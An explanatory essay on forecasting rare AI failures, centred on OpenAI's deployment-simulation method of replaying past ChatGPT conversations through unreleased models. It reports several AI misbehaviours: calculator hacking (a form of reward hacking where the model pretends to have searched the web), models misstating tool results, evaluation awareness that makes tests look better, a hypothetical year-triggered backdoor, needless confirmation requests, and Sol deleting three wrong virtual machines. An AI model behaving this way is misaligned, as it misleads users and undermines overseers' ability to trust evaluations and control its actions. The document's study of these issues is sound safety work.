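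Failures can depend on small details of an input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models many variations of simple arithmetic problems. In one problem about coloured golf balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A test that left out 2/7 would have made the model look more than five times as reliable as it was.

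The wording of a request can also affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmful requests without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, the most dangerous of 25 rewordings raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A test with only one version of each question could miss this, even if it covered every subject that customers ask about.

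More test inputs help, but a good statistical fit doesn't show that there are enough. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used 2,000 prompts to estimate how quickly toxicity scores become rarer as they get more extreme, with and without interference in the model. The apparent difference between the two conditions shrank 30-fold when Zhou used 30,000 prompts, even though the smaller samples had passed a standard test of fit. Jones and colleagues avoid this estimate by assuming the Gumbel pattern. Zhou's results partly support this assumption, since the most extreme scores of all four models were consistent with it after a change of scale.

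Sampling from today's inputs, however extensive, would not reveal a failure that depends on something new. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton considers examining the model's internal workings more promising than sampling. Another partial remedy is to take test inputs from real conversations, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) do at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. However, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably be missing from a sample of a million.

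### Cheaper measurements and more predictable models

Sampling many answers to every question is expensive. Kim and colleagues calculated that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 10 million answers.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from a copy they have deliberately made less safe. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy gives a harmful answer one time in five, and the normal model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the normal model's rate is 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling, but it requires access to the model's internal workings, which a toymaker renting a model from another company usually doesn't have.

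In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. They used it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate the probability of extremely long replies, with as few as 200 evaluations. But a mathematical procedure generates the prompts from pieces of text, and they warn that the results aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. A toymaker could use the method to compare two models, but not to learn how many children would hear something harmful.

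Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly use a small sample of inputs to forecast the worst scores in a large set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. A gentler version, tested on the toxic messages, cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

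As with OpenAI's training against its own sycophancy score, the model could have improved its score without becoming safer. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the retrained one never did.

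### Chains that the forecast leaves out

All these methods estimate the frequency of a behaviour that somebody has already identified. OpenAI would not have learned from them in April 2025 that it should look for flattery. A team can use hazard analysis to identify possible harms, then use forecasts to help decide which are likely enough to delay a release.

Jones and colleagues also measure failure one reply at a time, which works for a request for hazardous information but less well for a conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models with users who said they intended to treat their own medical problems. Only 26.4% of first replies were unsafe, but 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations contained an unsafe reply by the third reply. One model gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini, but more of its conversations that began safely later became unsafe (96.2%, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4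 Mini). A forecast based on first replies could therefore lead a company to choose the wrong model.

Some comparisons between models still hold as conversations get longer. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models for behaviour that encourages emotional dependence, such as flattery or claims to have feelings. The models broke the researchers' rules more often in later replies than in opening ones, but the differences between models followed much the same pattern in both.

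The formula for aggregate risk is also harder to apply to conversations, because each reply affects what the person says next. A tester could treat a whole conversation as one input, but would then need to simulate the person's side of it, which Angell and colleagues leave to future work. Forecasting further ahead is also harder. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026), the average error grew from 0.17 for forecasts one exchange ahead to 0.43 for forecasts five exchanges ahead.

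In principle, testers could apply this method to the first step of the Portland incident, using the Echo's highest near-miss scores to forecast how often ordinary speech would wake it. They would still have to measure separately how often a false wake led to a message.

Every device in the family's cold flat worked as designed, so a test that scored each device's output would give a failure probability of zero. The same is true of the camera left filming in the dark. To apply the method to such homes, testers would have to score the state of the whole home and use a representative sample of homes and routines as test inputs.

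Even when a harmful reply is easy to define, the chance of harm depends not only on how often the model gives it but also on how often people act on it. Suppose a developer forecasts that a talking toy will make ten dangerous suggestions a day across all the homes that own one. If one in ten children who hear a suggestion follows it, that is one child a day, but if one in 10,000 does, it is one child every 1,000 days. Testing the model more thoroughly would improve the estimate of ten suggestions a day, but not the estimate of how many children would follow them.

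## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

A company that already runs a chatbot can sample its customers' past questions as a substitute for future ones, which it cannot sample. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for this, which it calls deployment simulation. Its staff take conversations that people had with the current model and have the unreleased model write the next reply.

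### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues, who developed the method, divide it into five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each message and everything before it, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model reply to each message.
3. Run an automated search of the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have a language model grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
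5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a cake recipe, then for a version without nuts, then how to double it. If the sample includes the second message, GPT-5.4 receives the first request, GPT-5.2's recipe and the request for a version without nuts, and writes its own answer. Because the messages come from real conversations, nobody has to invent them or guess which ones matter.

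The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that identified the users. The conversations covered four "Thinking" releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, 11 were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

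The researchers worked out their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. GPT-5.4 was the fairer test because they made its forecasts before seeing the real rates. They registered these forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and revised them on 20 April, after the release, once they had made the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the real rates the next day.

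### Which faults would become more common

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual safety tests, a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The test covers nine categories of disallowed content. Across the three newer releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

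Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so the test couldn't show a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times, a much narrower lead. Still, this is a real weakness of the difficult prompts, and the simulation avoided it without anyone having to write harder ones.

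### How common they would be

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. A simple alternative to simulation is to assume that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. The table gives six of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in the first three categories and less accurate in the last three.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
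|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encourages emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presents as true what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking (explained below) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real result. If the forecast rate is p, and K of N real replies show the fault, then

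score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. On this measure the simulation won in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of assuming no change (p = 0.66). In other words, if the two were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about two times in three by chance. Common faults have the most influence on the average. The simulation gained a lot on misstated tool results and lost almost exactly as much on doubtful facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

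The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true change is small. That makes sense, but the better result for large changes gives a company little reassurance, because it doesn't know before a release which categories will change that much.

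The simulation predicted rates better than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this result as confirmation because, after seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected an error that had put the difficult prompts at a disadvantage. With the forecasts they had registered before the release, p was 0.13.

Across all forecasts, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would be forecast as 15 or about 7. Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve because some faults are hundreds of times more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only which faults were common and which were rare would do quite well.

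### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, a fault that none of OpenAI's tests had been designed to find. Someone who asked for 18% of 245 might get the right answer but wrongly believe that the model had looked something up. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and classifies it as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its designers wanted.

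Williams and colleagues later found calculator hacking by running their automated search on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release. OpenAI could therefore have found the fault before any customer encountered it. The old conversations only needed to contain the kind of request that prompted the fault, not the fault itself.

This is one success, with a fairly common fault. It was also the only important new kind of misbehaviour that the team knew of in ChatGPT during those months, so the search could not be tested on others. For GPT-5.4, the team searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They assumed that the search would notice any fault that appeared at least ten times. A fault that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average in a sample of that size, so under this assumption the search would miss it in only about one in 200 samples, though it could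 miss rarer faults more often.

The simulation revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 but badly underestimated it in GPT-5.4. It forecast 17 cases per million replies, and the actual rate was 352, about 21 times as high. The fault had become three times as common, but a company relying on the forecast would have thought it had almost disappeared.

### Finding the source of an error

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model differently, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own real conversations. Let A be the forecast rate from GPT-5.2's conversations, B the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's conversations, and C the rate observed in real use. Then

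A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A and B differ only in the conversations, and B and C differ only in the environment. The difference in conversations caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold in any category. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least about eight (21/2.5).

The researchers suspect the main cause was running the simulation on different software from the system that serves customers, which they have since changed. They find this encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict how people will behave. But using past conversations may have added little error because successive GPT-5 models are similar. A release that changed what people use ChatGPT for could make that error larger.

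In a typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during that time. The team had sampled from long periods and now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

### Simulating the tools

Replays are also harder to run when the assistant can edit files or send messages. An unreleased model with access to real tools could cause the harm that staff were trying to forecast, but without any tools it can't do the task.

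OpenAI handles tool calls by having a second language model simulate what each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and read-only access to network services. When the unreleased model issued the same command as the original model, the second model could repeat the recorded result.

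To measure realism, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.4, identify which of two sessions was real and which was simulated. It identified the simulated session as real 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A perfect simulation would score 50%. This result shows only that one model couldn't reliably distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

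### Models that recognise a test

Realism matters partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes models that sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to appear better aligned with what their makers want. A launch test would then make the model look safer than it is. The problem can also grow during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the share of one model's responses showing awareness of a test rose from 2% in an early version to 20.6% in a late one.

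Models can easily recognise ordinary safety tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, apparently because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classed only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. When it mistook a real conversation for a test, this was often because the user was doing schoolwork or trying out the model's abilities.

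A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for explicit remarks about being evaluated. These appeared in 26.8% of responses in tests designed to provoke scheming, 0.018% in real use and 0.007% in the simulation.

The simulated conversations contained fewer such remarks than the real ones. A reader of the forum version of the paper by Williams and colleagues asked what triggers the remarks, and someone cited failing tools and other surprises, such as a file edited since the model last read it. A replay without working tools probably contains fewer of these surprises.

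The statement in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested" was a fair summary for chats with GPT-5.2, but it doesn't hold for every later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions.

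Astra also had fewer serious faults in this simulation, with 34 tasks flagged against 73 for Sol. It still had about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is good evidence that Astra didn't behave better because of detecting a test, unless it sometimes detected one without mentioning it in its reasoning. The same card reports that Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its reasoning.

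Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tested Astra in specially built scenarios, the kind of test that deployment simulation is meant to improve on. It found remarks about being evaluated in 41% to 51% of Astra's responses. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's work with private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work on deployment simulation at OpenAI, tried public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, they replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat through newer models. WildChat is a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free use of ChatGPT.

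WildChat gave better predictions than its age would suggest. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were also correct about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Replaying its conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, although they took place before that model existed.

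Sheahan and Carroll found that the method's errors were about 37 times larger for faults connected with tools and longer tasks than for the other categories. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. A toy company would learn little from them about what its bear says after an hour of conversation.

Researchers can use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, and the two rankings placed them in almost the same order. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI's models, though replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the order.

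### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI was publishing such estimates before the June paper. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, calls the method "still experimental" and warns of significant biases in some estimates. By July, OpenAI was using the method in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising by 40%, to about 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health falling by roughly 40%, to 0.02%. There was no sign of calculator hacking.

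These forecasts compare a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so a bias that affects both should largely cancel. That is a sensible response to the errors with GPT-5.4. But OpenAI counted a change as significant if a change that large had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not correct for testing many categories. If nothing had changed in 20 categories, about two could still pass that test.

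The July card also shows how easily the fifth step can fail. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since April that it couldn't fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. For harassment, the April forecast for GPT-5.5 was 56 replies per 100,000 and the July forecast for Sol was 8.6, although OpenAI found no significant difference between the two models in that category. Most of the gap must therefore come from changes in the measurement. OpenAI promised to prioritize checking earlier forecasts in future cards.

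One later forecast did receive some support. The simulation of internal coding work predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. In one case, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it ran the deletion on three others instead.

OpenAI ran all of these checks itself. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the testing organisation Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception. If that review covers the simulations, it could provide a first independent opinion of them.

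### What a replay leaves out

Deployment simulation extends each conversation by a single reply. If the new model advises someone to resign, the simulation records the advice but not whether the person resigned. The old model also wrote all the earlier replies. In a conversation with 60 replies, it wrote the first 59, so the simulation can miss bad behaviour that the new model would have drifted into by then. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several exchanges and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. This suggests that relying on the old model's replies mattered little for the faults they tracked in ChatGPT, though it could matter more for a toy that a child talks to for an hour.

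Replaying past conversations can't measure effects that build up over weeks. One of the 20 categories covers replies that encourage emotional dependence, but grading a reply doesn't show whether the user became dependent. The forecast also underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would give such replies, and the actual rate was three times higher. Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update in April 2025, isn't one of the 20 categories, though a team could easily add it.

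Comparing the forecast with the rate observed after release can't reveal a fault that the grader misses, because the same grader scores both sets of conversations. If it misses half of all cases, a forecast of 20 and an observed rate of 20 will match even though the true rate is 40. Graders for deception also rely on the model's written reasoning, so they would become less accurate if models wrote down less of it.

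The study's sample excluded people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, conversations with attached files, and ChatGPT's temporary chats, where people may discuss what they least want anyone to keep. It also excluded everything that other companies send to OpenAI's models, so a forecast for ChatGPT doesn't directly cover the talking toys that run on the same models. OpenAI estimates that the method can't measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages. To study those, a company would need to extrapolate or look for failures deliberately.

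A toy company could replay its own customers' conversations before switching to a new model, if parents had agreed to let it keep them. It would have nothing to replay for its first toy. New features have a similar problem, because nobody has used them yet. For the Echo's messaging feature, Amazon could have started from recorded false wakes, but a replay of a single reply would have ended at "To whom?", two exchanges before Alexa mistakenly heard "right".

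A connected home is even harder to replay, because the recording stops being valid as soon as the new assistant does something different. If the old assistant left the heating on and the new one turns it off, every later temperature in the log is wrong. The maker would have to simulate the house, much as OpenAI simulates a coder's tools, including devices from other companies that it may not know the workings of. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that crosses an empty flat every morning could set off a thermostat's motion sensor, and the thermostat could learn to heat the flat at that time. A simulation that omitted how the thermostat learns would miss this.
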